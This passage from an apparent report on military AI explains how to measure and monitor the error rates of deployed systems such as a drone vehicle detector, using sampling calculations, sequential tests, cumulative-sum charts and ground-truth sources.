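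Somebody first has to measure the old method, and few headquarters will know how often tired analysts overlook a vehicle at four in the morning. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human" while discussing a friendly-fire incident from 2011. A single incident doesn't show how often people make such mistakes. To establish a baseline, the team would have to give analysts and the detector the same images, under realistic time pressure, and score both against the same answers.

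Even a measured baseline may be the wrong one if it covers only the images people had time to examine. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, notes that algorithms can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Suppose analysts recognise 84% of vehicles in the images they examine but have time for only a quarter of the footage. They will find 21% of all the vehicles. Software that recognises only 60% but searches everything will find almost three times as many.

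The software is clearly better than the analysts at a broad search, but clearly worse at deciding about one image that an analyst has time to study. The fairest way to test a whole system is often to compare a unit that has the detector with one that doesn't. American operational testing offers a model because, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), it measures a system's overall ability to accomplish a mission.

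Error rates can also be equal even when one set of errors is more serious. Suppose 10% of the analysts' flags and 10% of the detector's flags are wrong. The analysts' wrong flags are mostly wrecks, while the detector's include some ambulances. A headquarters that treated the two as equivalent would accept much greater danger to civilians. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and likelihood, and the comparison between analysts and detector should cover both. The team could keep the 10% limit for all wrong flags and add a far lower one for ambulances and other protected vehicles.

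Machines can also repeat a mistake more consistently than people. If one analyst mistakes a type of grain trailer for a rocket launcher, a colleague may recognise the trailer, but a detector that has learned the same mistake may flag every such trailer in the region on the same morning.

At a constant error rate, more output means more errors. If a headquarters goes from 1,000 flags a day to 5,000 and 10% are still wrong, wrong flags rise from 100 to 500. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths doesn't prove that the software made individual strikes less accurate, since the number or type of strikes could also have changed. But claims that AI targeting is at least as safe as the old method need evidence about harm, which detection scores alone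 can't provide.

### Errors in summaries and autonomous actions

A language model's intelligence summary is harder to score than a flag because one page can be right in some places and wrong in others, so a practical unit to score is the individual claim. Suppose a model summarises 12 reports about a bridge, and in one of them a patrol reported two trucks that were "possibly military". If the summary describes two military trucks, that claim is unsupported. It is an error even if the trucks turn out to be military, because the reports gave no basis for certainty.

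An omission is something the reader needed that the summary leaves out, such as a report that the bridge can't carry tanks. To count omissions fairly, an expert should list the essential facts before reading the summary, because fluent text can make it hard to notice what is missing. The share of claims that are supported is similar to precision, and the share of essential facts that the summary includes is similar to recall.

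A wrong source is a citation that does not support the claim attached to it. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) presents an assistant that cites a Brazilian Air Force manual when helping analysts identify radars and other electronic equipment. If the assistant took a frequency from the manual's description of a height-finding radar and attached it to an early-warning radar, the page and the number would both be real, so the analyst would have to read the passage to find the mistake. Even when a claim is true, a wrong citation prevents the reader from checking it and can make one source look like two.

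Serious errors in summaries need their own limits because general measures of writing quality can miss them. For generated content, *Measuring Reliability* mentions fluency, coherence, diversity and alignment with what the user wanted. A well-written summary that puts a minefield on the wrong side of a river could score well on all four. The team should count the summaries that contain at least one serious error, as well as the individual claims that are wrong. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 40% of summaries with 25 claims will contain at least one error.

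If a claim in the model's summary accurately repeats a false report, the error comes from the intelligence rather than the model. A team that records it as a model error may ask the supplier to retrain the model when the real problem is an unreliable informant.

An autonomous system can often complete a task in many acceptable ways, so it makes little sense to compare each action with a single correct answer. The Ministry of Defence accepts that individual actions may be unpredictable even when a system's overall activity is predictable, but it requires measures to constrain the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. For a driverless supply vehicle, an error could be leaving the approved area, driving on when it should have stopped, or failing to deliver the supplies.

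The team must choose what to count here too. As with the aircraft engine controller, the share of correct commands could hide a single disastrous one, so a limit per mission or per kilometre would reflect the danger better. Whether stopping is an error also depends on the context. Stopping when the vehicle cannot interpret a situation may be safe on a training ground but could kill its passengers on a road under fire.

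### Warning levels

A warning level is a value at which staff start looking for a problem while performance is still acceptable. If the vehicle detector normally gets 6% of its flags wrong, the team might set a warning at 8%, or 160 wrong flags a day. The detector still meets its requirement at 8% but fails it above 10%, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

The warning level should be far enough above normal performance that chance variation rarely triggers it, and far enough below the limit to leave time to investigate. A warning at 6.1% would go off so often that staff would learn to ignore it, while one at 9.9% would leave almost no time to act.

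Teams also have to say whether a "target" is a minimum or an aspiration. The National Academies describe US Air Force test plans as containing both thresholds and objectives. In American procurement, a threshold is usually the minimum acceptable value and an objective is the better result hoped for. If the objective were 5% wrong flags, a supplier could miss it without breaching the 10% limit.

A headquarters changes the operational requirement if it treats the limit as only a warning, for example by recording 11% for several weeks and deciding that it can live with the extra work. The person who accepted the original risk should then agree to the new limit in writing, with reasons beyond the detector's failure to meet the old one.

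## Choosing how often to check performance

The team responsible for the vehicle detector has set a limit of 10% wrong flags and wants to be almost certain of noticing a rate of 20%. It still has to decide how many of the 2,000 daily flags to have checked. JSP 936 does not specify a number, although the Ministry of Defence requires quality work to be in proportion to an AI's risk and maturity. The version of the American Responsible AI Toolkit that Tradewind AI publishes online is no more precise. It calls for risk assessments "on a regular schedule".

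A team can work out its own rate by starting from the harm it could bear if the detector failed tonight and nobody noticed. It needs these inputs:

- V, the number of outputs a day (2,000 flags)
- p0 and p1, the acceptable and unacceptable error rates (10% and 20%)
- E, the number of excess errors the team can tolerate before it finds out (400 wrong flags)
- L, the delay before ground truth arrives (one day)
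- n, the number of checks it takes to tell p1 from p0 (about 102)

Excess errors are those beyond what the limit already allows. In this example, 400 of them would cost the analysts 40 hours.

### From tolerable harm to a daily number

At an error rate of 20%, the detector produces 400 wrong flags a day instead of 200, so the excess is 200 a day. The longest delay the team can tolerate is

D = E / (V × (p1 − p0)) = 400 / (2,000 × 0.10) = 2 days.

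Ground truth takes one of those days to arrive, which leaves one day to collect the sample:

Daily checks ≥ n / (D − L) = 102 / (2 − 1) = 102.

The sample size depends on two risks. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 10%, and it wants a 90% chance of an alarm (the test's "power") when the true rate is 20%. The usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 1.282 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]².

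The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the normal curve that cut off 5% and 10%. The top of the fraction measures how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom is the gap the team wants to detect. The result is 101.2, which rounds up to 102. The team then raises an alarm if 16 or more of the 102 flags are wrong. An exact calculation gives a false-alarm risk of 4.7% and a power of 89%, so the first day's test would miss about one failure in nine.

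This test reverses the burden of proof set by the confidence level in the requirement. Approval required evidence that the detector met the limit, but in service the detector keeps running until a sample shows that it doesn't. A detector with a true rate of 12% would trigger this alarm only about one day in six.

If the headquarters can spare only 20 checks a day, collecting 102 results takes about five days. About 1,000 excess errors get through in that time, and another 200 get through during the wait for ground truth. The table shows how the required rate changes when only one input changes.

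| Situation | Tolerable delay (D) | Time left for sampling | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 days | 1 day | 102 |
| Ground truth after 12 hours | 2 days | 1.5 days | 68 |
| Ground truth after 36 hours | 2 days | 0.5 days | 204 |
| Team tolerates 1,000 excess errors | 5 days | 4 days | 26 |
| Unacceptable rate of 15%, so n = 362 | 4 days | 3 days | 121 |
| Output doubles to 4,000 flags | 1 day | None | No rate is enough |

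The last row matters most for a headquarters that buys AI to process more footage. With 4,000 flags a day, the 400 excess errors have already happened by the time the first ground truth arrives, so checking every flag wouldn't help. The team would have to get evidence faster, cut the output, accept more errors or have people confirm flags before anyone uses them.

### What the calculation assumes

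The first assumption is random sampling, which means that every flag has the same chance of being checked. An analyst who checks the first 102 flags each morning will mostly see footage from dawn. Scoring only the flags for which evidence happens to turn up also breaks this assumption. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), the American military made a similar mistake when it wanted to armour the parts of planes that had the most holes when they returned from combat. The statistician Abraham Wald recognised that planes hit in their most vulnerable parts had often not come back. Similarly, patrols can most easily verify flags beside safe roads, and the detector may do worse on the ground they avoid.

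The calculation also treats errors as independent, but six tractors working in one field may produce six wrong flags for the same reason. If the sample contains ten flags from each flight, and errors within a flight have a correlation of 0.1, the team would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many checks, or about 194. Taking fewer flags from each of more flights would avoid most of this increase.

The calculation also assumes that performance drops suddenly. If the error rate instead climbs by one percentage point a day, the team will reach its limit of 400 excess errors on the sixth day, when the rate is only 16%. That day's test would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of raising an alarm.

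Even a sudden failure can take longer to detect than the formula predicts, because it may begin halfway through a sample, where good flags from before the failure dilute the bad ones. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) analyses a monitor that tests, at fixed review times, whether a deployed decision is still good enough. After an abrupt change large enough to detect, the delay is at most roughly the width of the data window plus the spacing between reviews. If the detector's team reviews its results after every 102 checks, the worst case is about 204 checks, or two days instead of one. A team that could not tolerate a single error beyond the 400 should double its checking rate.

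### Wald's sequential test

Checking a fixed sample wastes effort when the early results already make the answer clear. If 12 of the first 20 flags in a sample of 102 are wrong, reviewers don't need to check the other 82.

*A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, traces the solution to wartime work on munitions. A captain in the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was studying anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers and wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending a trial early. Conversable Economist, which calls him a general, reports his observation that an experienced person on the firing range could often judge new ordnance after a few hundred rounds, while the official test took thousands. Factory inspection already had a simpler version of the idea. In 1929, Dodge and Romig had proposed taking a small first sample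 to identify very good and very bad batches of goods, and a larger sample only for borderline batches.

Allen Wallis, who directed a group of statisticians at Columbia University, and the economist Milton Friedman took the problem to Wald. Wald doubted that anything would come of it, but he telephoned two days later to say that he had found tests more powerful than the existing ones. American officials thought the method useful enough to keep it secret from the enemy for a time. Wald (1945) set out the full theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

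*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a test in which the investigator chooses two rates and the risk of a wrong decision at each. The detector's team has already done this. It now keeps a running score of how much more likely the results are at a 20% error rate than at a 10% rate. A wrong flag is twice as likely at 20%, so the team adds the natural logarithm (ln) of 2, or 0.69. A correct flag is slightly less likely at 20% (0.8 against 0.9), so the team subtracts 0.12. If the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, the team raises an alarm. If it falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, the team accepts that the detector is working. If the score is between these limits, the team checks another flag. From a score of zero, five wrong flags in a row would raise an alarm, and 20 correct ones in a row would end the test.

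This takes about 54 checks on average, whether the true rate is 10% or 20%. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer checks on average at either rate. A rate between them takes longer to judge. At about 14.5%, the average is around 80 checks, and an unlucky run can exceed 102, so a team shouldn't budget for only 54. Wojton and colleagues cite advice in an American military handbook on reliability testing to allow for the maximum test time, because a plan based on the expected time can overrun.

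For the headquarters with only 20 checks a day, the sequential test would cut the average sampling time from five days to less than three. About 540 excess errors would still get through before the sample was complete, which is more than the 400 the headquarters can tolerate.

The saving also depends on getting the results one at a time. Wojton and colleagues point out that sequential methods are awkward when scoring a test takes longer than the gap between tests. A one-day wait for ground truth creates this problem, because the team will have picked tomorrow's flags before it can score today's. The team could still store the evidence as it comes in and have an analyst go through it flag by flag until the test ends. This would save the analyst time, but the team would still have to wait a day for ground truth.

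Wojton and colleagues think sequential analysis has been underused in recent Pentagon testing, partly because test plans fix the number of runs early on. A monitoring plan that required exactly 102 checks a day would also make sequential analysis hard to use. The plan could instead set the two error rates, the two risks and a maximum number of checks.

### Cumulative-sum charts and false alarms

Wald's test ends with a decision, but the team has to keep monitoring because a detector that passes today can fail next month. Every test brings another chance of a false alarm. If the team repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm risk every day for 30 days, and the detector works properly throughout, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. After a few false alarms, the staff may stop investigating.

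A cumulative-sum chart combines evidence from successive checks instead of starting again with each one. A simple version for the detector would add six points for a wrong flag and subtract one for a correct flag. The score never goes below zero, and the team raises an alarm when it reaches 50. When one flag in seven is wrong (about 14%), the points added and subtracted balance. Below that rate the score tends to stay near zero, and above it the score climbs.

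The floor at zero is essential. A detector with an error rate of 10% loses an average of 0.3 points per check, so without the floor, a month of good results would take its score to about 900 points below zero. If the detector then failed, the score would have to climb all the way back before anyone received a warning.

The alarm level determines how fast and how reliable the alarm is. Engineers describe both with the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software guide, defines as the average number of observations before a signal. With the alarm at 50, a detector at the 10% limit triggers a false alarm about once in 9,500 checks, or once every three months at 102 checks a day. If the rate jumps to 20% while the score is at zero, the alarm takes about 110 checks on average. The daily test is about as fast but gives a false alarm roughly every three weeks. Lowering the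 alarm level to 40 would cut the average delay to about 85 checks but cause a false alarm every month.

The advantage is largest when a shift is small and lasting. SigmaXL, another software company, compares a cumulative-sum chart with an ordinary control chart that judges each observation separately. Both are set to give one false alarm in about 370 observations. The cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations on average, and the ordinary chart after about 44.

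Many organisations still monitor deployed models with repeated one-off tests. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that these tests assume the sample size was chosen before anyone saw the data, which isn't true of continuous monitoring. Even a method that controls false alarms within each window of data doesn't control them over the system's lifetime, because the number of windows keeps growing.

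*Who Drifted* (2026) compared tests for drift on streams of evaluations of language-model output, where the judge that scores the output can drift as well as the system. A rolling test of a kind common in industry raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift from one data set and 67% from another. An "anytime-valid" test raised false alarms on about 3% and detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes. A method closely related to the cumulative-sum chart also limited false alarms, but it missed a subtle real change and needed extra data for calibration.

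An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts and however often people look. The test can be thought of as a gambler betting against the claim that the detector is still within its limit. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to get richer, and the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most one in 20. A team that raises an alarm only when the gambler's money reaches 20 times the stake therefore has a false-alarm risk of at most 5% over the whole deployment. However, the alarm may come later than it would from a less cautious method.

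Researchers have begun to adapt this approach to the practical problems of deployed AI. *WATCH* (2025) extends the work that began with Wald to tests that an operator can stop at any time. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) deals with models that adjust themselves during use. Its alarm goes off when the evidence shows that the error has passed a set tolerance, which closely matches the idea of an acceptable limit. One version needs no newly labelled examples. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels more directly by combining a limited number of them with information already available for every output. For the detector, this might be its own confidence score or the weather.

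False alarms can also come from samples that are too small for the method. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data that had not changed. The checks compared inputs with a reference set and did not measure errors. The Population Stability Index, which is widely used in industry, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common method, averaged fewer than 0.5 days with false alarms at every batch size. Singh recommends a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so they give little support for that advice. The study is small and has one author, and its exact figures will not apply to drone footage. A unit that sees only 50 vehicles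 a day should still test its monitoring method on data without drift before relying on its alarms.

### Failures too rare for sampling

Ordinary wrong flags are common enough to count. The detector's team also has a far lower limit for wrong flags on ambulances and other protected vehicles, but a day's sample will usually contain none of these.

Drug safety researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect, and they use the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients has the side effect, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. By the same rule, if 300 checks of the detector's flags find no ambulance, ambulances probably make up no more than 1% of its flags. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

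A rate of 1% would still mean 20 ambulances a day. The upper limit of 1% holds only if the checkers recognise every ambulance. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit rises to 1.25%. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 60 of the 300 flags came from snowy images, the upper limit for those images is 5%.

To confirm a limit of one ambulance in 10,000 flags, the team would need 30,000 clean checks, which would take 294 days at 102 checks a day. A limit of one in a million would require three million clean checks and take about 80 years. Checking all 2,000 daily flags would shorten this to just over four years, but the supplier will probably retrain the model long before then, and the results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

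Targeted testing can provide stronger evidence with less work. If the team shows the detector 3,000 varied images of ambulances and it flags none as military, the error rate per ambulance is probably below 0.1%. If the drones pass over 50 ambulances a day, the detector should wrongly flag no more than about one every 20 days. A limit of one in 10,000 flags would have allowed one every five days. However, the result holds only for ambulances that look like those in the test, which may exclude ones covered in mud or carrying unfamiliar markings. For a failure that could kill people, the team also needs safeguards that don't depend on knowing the error rate, such as a rule that no one may strike a target based on a flag alone.

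### Fixed, weighted and event-triggered checks

With a fixed rate, the team takes a random sample of the same size every day. This can catch a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, but most of the checks go to images where the detector rarely goes wrong.

A risk-weighted rate directs more checks to difficult or dangerous cases. Before the unit moved north, a random sample of 102 flags would have contained only about five from snow, too few to judge the detector there. If the team took 34 each from farmland, woodland and snow, it would learn much more about snow. But with error rates of 5%, 20% and 60% respectively, about 28% of the flags in this sample would be wrong, even though the true overall rate is still 10%. To estimate the overall rate correctly, the team has to work out the error rate in each condition and weight it by that condition's share of all flags.

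Weighting can also make the overall estimate more precise. The most efficient split of the 102 checks would be roughly 69 for farmland, 24 for woodland and ten for snow. About 76 checks split in the same proportions would be as precise as a simple random sample of 102. The gain is modest because errors are common in this example. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses systems whose errors are extremely rare, where simple random sampling wastes most of a small labelling budget. Its method divides the outputs into groups and samples more heavily where errors seem likely, using the model's own scores even if poorly calibrated.

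The team's idea of where errors are likely may be out of date. If the team spends almost all its checks on snow and woodland, and the enemy puts inflatable launchers in open fields, it will check few of them. Every flag should therefore have some chance of being checked.

Event-triggered checks respond to a known change. If a retrained model arrives at noon, the team can check its first 102 flags straight away, so the sample won't mix flags from before and after the change. The American toolkit lists events that may call for a fresh assessment, including new functions, drift, new risks and geopolitical changes. A British team could add a move to a new region, a replacement camera or the first snowfall.

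Such checks can save a lot of work. A headquarters that checked 20 flags a day, and a further 102 after each of three known changes, would make 906 checks in a 30-day month, compared with 3,060 at the full fixed rate of 102 a day. It would still need about five days to collect enough evidence of a failure that came without warning, such as one caused by new enemy decoys. That delay is reasonable for a tool whose errors waste an hour of somebody's time. The detector, with its tolerance of 400 excess errors, needs at least 102 checks a day, plus extra checks after an event.

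### Maintenance intervals as a precedent

Defence engineers have long had to decide how often to inspect equipment that usually works. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a report written at United Airlines for the US Defense Department, Nowlan and Heap (1978) challenged the belief that more frequent overhauls always make equipment safer. They concluded that a maintenance policy based only on a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate (quoted in WBDG, an American building-design guide). This is a good reason to be wary of checking an AI system only because a fixed period, such as six months, has passed.

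Reliability-centred maintenance bases the inspection interval on how a part fails. A crack in a metal part, for instance, becomes visible some time before the part breaks. Engineers call the time from the first detectable sign to the failure the P-F interval, and Maintenance World (2013) notes that it is usually an average, because parts don't all fail at the same speed. The US Naval Air Systems Command's *Guidelines for the Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Process* (NAVAIR, 2005) covers aircraft, engines and weapon systems. For failures that affect safety or the environment, it sets the inspection interval by dividing the P-F interval by the number of inspections that have to fit into it, according to Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination*. That number depends on the acceptable probability of missing the fault.

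Suppose a crack takes 600 flying hours to grow from visible to dangerous and each inspection has a 90% chance of finding it. If inspections are independent, three in a row will miss the crack once in 1,000 times. If that risk is acceptable, engineers should inspect the part every 200 hours. The formula for the detector also starts from the time available before the harm becomes unacceptable and allows for the chance that a check will miss the problem.

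*Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a separate paper with the same title, offers an even closer parallel. It describes four types of scheduled task, one of which is an inspection to find failures that the crew hasn't noticed. A backup pump, for example, may have been broken for months before anyone needs it. Similarly, a detector that has begun to make twice as many mistakes still produces flags that look normal to the analyst.

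But software doesn't wear out like a machine part. Its performance can collapse overnight after snowfall or an update, leaving no P-F interval (the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the failure itself) in which to catch the decline. An enemy may also change its behaviour because it has learned how the detector works, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting for cracks. And although a single inspection can be enough to reject a metal part, the team can learn almost nothing about a detector's error rate from one wrong flag.

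A faulty update can also make ten units running the same model lose performance on the same day, whereas ten aircraft engines of the same type will develop cracks at different times. Because the units share a model, they could pool their checks. If each did ten or 11 checks of the new version, the combined 102 would probably reveal a serious fault in the model. The pooled result could still hide a local problem, such as snow at one base, so units working in unusual conditions would need their own samples.

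## Finding out whether outputs were correct

The checking rates for the vehicle detector depend on someone being able to tell within about a day whether a flag was right. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) describes monitoring a deployed model as continual validation, meaning an ongoing test of whether the model still meets its users' needs. Testing the model requires correct answers to compare its outputs against, and a headquarters at war has to work these out from whatever evidence it can get.

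### Sources of ground truth

The delays in this table are rough illustrations, not measurements.

| Source | Delay | Main weakness | What it never covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second analyst's reading | Minutes to hours | The same camouflage can fool both the analyst and the detector | Images that nobody sends for review |
| Another sensor | Minutes to days | The vehicle may have moved between the two images | Places outside the sensor's view |
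| Later intelligence, such as a patrol report or captured document | Days to months | Reports can be false or hard to match to one flag | Objects that nobody reports on |
| Maintenance findings | Days to a year | A worn part doesn't show exactly when it would have failed | Parts that nobody opens |
| Damage assessment after a strike | Minutes to weeks | A wreck may not show what the object was | Anything that nobody struck |

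A second analyst is the only source quick and plentiful enough for 102 checks a day, but the analyst judges the same image as the detector. If an enemy's inflatable launcher looks convincing from above, both may mistake it for a real one, and the log will record the flag as correct. An inflatable has no warm engine, so a thermal camera could expose it unless the enemy has put a heater inside.

When an AI advises an operator, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends identifying alternative sources of information and where they came from. The purpose is to assess how much the AI influences the operator, but a monitoring team could also use the list to identify evidence that is independent of the AI. A radar operator's report that "a launcher is present" does little to confirm a detector's output if the operator copied the detector's label.

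When an AI tool predicts maintenance faults, missed faults are easier to find than false alarms, whereas the reverse is true for the vehicle detector. If the tool predicts that a helicopter gearbox will fail within 50 flying hours and mechanics replace it, they may find a worn bearing, but they will never know whether the gearbox would have lasted. If the tool wrongly classifies a gearbox as healthy, the failure will probably become obvious.

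Damage assessment has to establish what a strike hit and what damage it did. Drone footage may show a burning lorry within minutes, but it might take weeks to learn whether the lorry carried ammunition or flour. Automation could speed up part of this work. *NSWC Panama City Division's MEASUR* (Love-vonKnoblauch, 2026) describes a US Navy project that aims to assess physical damage to underwater objects automatically. If a navy used such a tool to score other AI systems, the tool's mistakes would affect their measured error rates.

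It is sometimes impossible to find out whether an output was correct. If an AI predicts an attack on a bridge and the commander sends reinforcements, the enemy may call off the attack, so the prediction could have been right even though nothing happened. A team also can't learn how a rejected plan would have turned out, but it can still score the parts that can be checked, such as travel times and fuel estimates.

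### When evidence covers only some outputs

Analysts who review only the detector's flags can estimate its precision (the share of flags that are right) but not its recall (the share of real vehicles it flags). At the acceptable limit in the earlier example, the detector flags 2,000 of a day's one million image sections and misses 450 vehicles, which are scattered among the 998,000 sections that no analyst opens.

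To find missed vehicles, analysts have to review a random sample of unflagged sections. This is slow because only about one in 2,200 of these sections contains a vehicle. Reviewing 10,000 sections at ten seconds each would take almost 28 analyst hours, more than the 20 hours a day that the headquarters can spare for ruling out wrong flags. The analysts would expect to find four or five missed vehicles in that sample.

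If the analysts found five missed vehicles, they would estimate about 500 across all the unflagged sections, and a recall of 78%. But with so few finds, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 61% to 92%. They couldn't tell from this sample whether recall was an acceptable 80% or an unacceptable 71%. To estimate the number of missed vehicles to within about 20%, they would need to review about 213,000 sections, which would take nearly 600 hours.

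Using the detector's scores to choose which sections analysts check can reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose 300 of the 450 missed vehicles are in 20,000 sections that scored just below the cut-off. If the analysts take 2,000 of their 10,000 sections from this group and the other 8,000 from the rest, the margin of error for the number of missed vehicles shrinks by about a third. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from vehicles in sections that the detector scored well below the cut-off, such as those under unfamiliar netting.

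A second sensor offers another way to estimate recall. If radar independently locates 500 vehicles and the detector has flagged 400 of them, the detector's recall appears to be 80%. This estimate will be too high if the same conditions cause both sensors to miss vehicles. Suppose 1,500 of the day's 2,250 vehicles are in the open, where the detector finds 90%, and 750 are under trees, where it finds 60%. Its true recall is 80%, but if the radar locates only vehicles in the open, the estimate will be 90%.

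The unit can also easily test the detector on its own vehicles, because trackers report where they are. This measures only how well the detector finds that type of vehicle, driven by crews who may not be hiding from it.

Strikes create a different bias. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 of the 2,000 flagged objects, and later evidence confirms that 98 were military vehicles. The share of correct flags among all 2,000 could be lower, because officers had already rejected the doubtful ones and may have chosen clear images of large vehicles in open country. A team that reported 98% as the detector's success rate would be crediting the detector with the officers' judgement.

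Even a random sample becomes selective if evidence arrives for only part of it. Suppose the team picks 102 flags at random but obtains ground truth for only 80, of which eight are wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, exactly at the limit. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 8%, if all 22 unresolved flags were right, to 29%, if all 22 were wrong. The team should report that range along with the number of unresolved flags, and spend any extra reconnaissance on those flags before choosing new ones.

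### When the reference is wrong

The people who provide the ground truth also make mistakes. Suppose 900 of the detector's 1,000 flags are correct, and an analyst rejects 5% of the correct flags and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The analyst then rejects 45 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so the measured error rate is 12.5% although the true rate is 10%. A detector that meets its limit can therefore appear to fail.

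In general, if e is the true error rate, a the share of correct flags that the analyst rejects, and b the share of wrong flags that the analyst accepts, then

measured rate = e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a.

The same analyst happens to measure a true rate of 20% correctly, but measures a true rate of 10% as 12.5%. The team therefore has to tell 12.5% from 20%, which takes 199 checks instead of 102 for the same risks of a false alarm and a missed failure.

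Reference errors matter even more for a very accurate system. If only 2% of its flags were wrong, the analyst would measure an error rate of 6.5%, and most of the apparent errors would be the analyst's own.

A team that knows a and b can work backwards:

e = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the first example, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of a and b. If the analyst rejected 8% of correct flags instead of 5%, the true rate would be about 6%. The team can estimate both figures by slipping in images whose contents it already knows, preferably ones as difficult as those from the field.

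The analyst's errors can also make a bad detector look acceptable. Suppose the analyst sees the detector's label first and tends to trust it, accepting half of its wrong flags and rejecting 1% of its correct ones. A detector with a true error rate of 20% will then appear to have a rate of about 11%. For monitoring, analysts should therefore record their own reading before they see the label.

Using two analysts exposes some of these errors, but when most flags are right, the analysts can often agree by chance. If each analyst rejected a random 10% of flags without looking at the images, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the analysts agree on 90% of the flags, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement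 and 0 is what chance would produce.

When analysts disagree about whether a detector's flag is correct, a third analyst or another sensor should settle it so that the flag can still be counted. Disputed flags tend to be the hard cases, and the detector is probably wrong more often on them. Suppose analysts dispute 100 of 1,000 flags, and 40 of those are wrong, along with 60 of the other 900. Leaving out the disputed flags would lower the measured error rate from 10% to 6.7%.

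Some disagreements arise because analysts define a category differently. If one analyst counts a burnt-out tank as a usable vehicle and the other doesn't, more imagery won't help. The UK Ministry of Defence includes how accurately people outline and label objects among the properties of correct data, and the National Academies list trained labellers among the key components of a system for maintaining deployed models. Training needs to cover cases like the burnt-out tank, or the measured error rate will depend on which analysts are on shift.

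### Logging and getting data back

Ground truth may arrive weeks after an output, and analysts can't use it unless they can find the output it refers to. For each output, the log should contain the image, the time and place, the sensor and its settings, the model version, the confidence score and the cut-off. Analysts can then add their verdict, the evidence for it and the date it arrived. They also need to record whether they checked the flag as part of a random sample or because it looked suspicious, so that they can separate the two groups.

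The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to record the provenance of data from collection until the AI processes it, and to keep all data that influences the output under version control. The National Academies say that US Air Force aircraft and other platforms that use AI must be able to record sensor data and send it back in a form that engineers can easily use for training. They also say that programme offices have to write this into the requirements for the platform and its sensors.

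A drone often can't send back every image section. If each section takes up 100 kilobytes, a day's million sections come to 100 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. A random sample of 10,000 sections would take just over two hours. Software on the drone can choose the sample before transmission, as long as the sample includes sections that the detector didn't flag.

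According to the National Academies, some driverless-car systems save data only when the AI and the human driver disagree. This is an efficient way to collect mistakes for retraining, but it can't provide an error rate on its own because it omits the moments when driver and AI agreed, including those when both were wrong. A defence team could use the same method and also save a small random sample to estimate the error rate.

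Many commercial monitoring tools are designed for a constant, fast connection. In 2023 the National Academies warned that most Air Force operations lack one, especially in a crisis, and knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the service's needs. They expected trained people in the field would have to retrain and retest some models on local computers, then send the updates to a central system once a connection was available.

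A lost connection also affects the monitoring rate. The vehicle detector's team can tolerate a two-day delay in learning of a serious failure. If a drone stores its images and returns after three days, checking them will be too late to meet that limit, however many are checked. The unit would need someone on the spot to check a few images, or a rule that people must confirm every flag until the data comes back. Some drones never return, and their loss may be related to the failure. If the detector misses air-defence launchers, the drones that flew near them are the most likely to be shot down, so the surviving logs will come disproportionately from flights where it didn't miss any.

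When a system is classified, the people who could interpret its data may not be allowed to see it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a model trained on classified data to carry at least the same classification, and teams must consider whether combining the data calls for a higher one. An engineer without clearance might therefore be unable to examine the images behind a rising error rate, and the error log is sensitive too. Cleared staff can label the images on a classified network and release only totals, but the supplier may need the images themselves to fix the fault.

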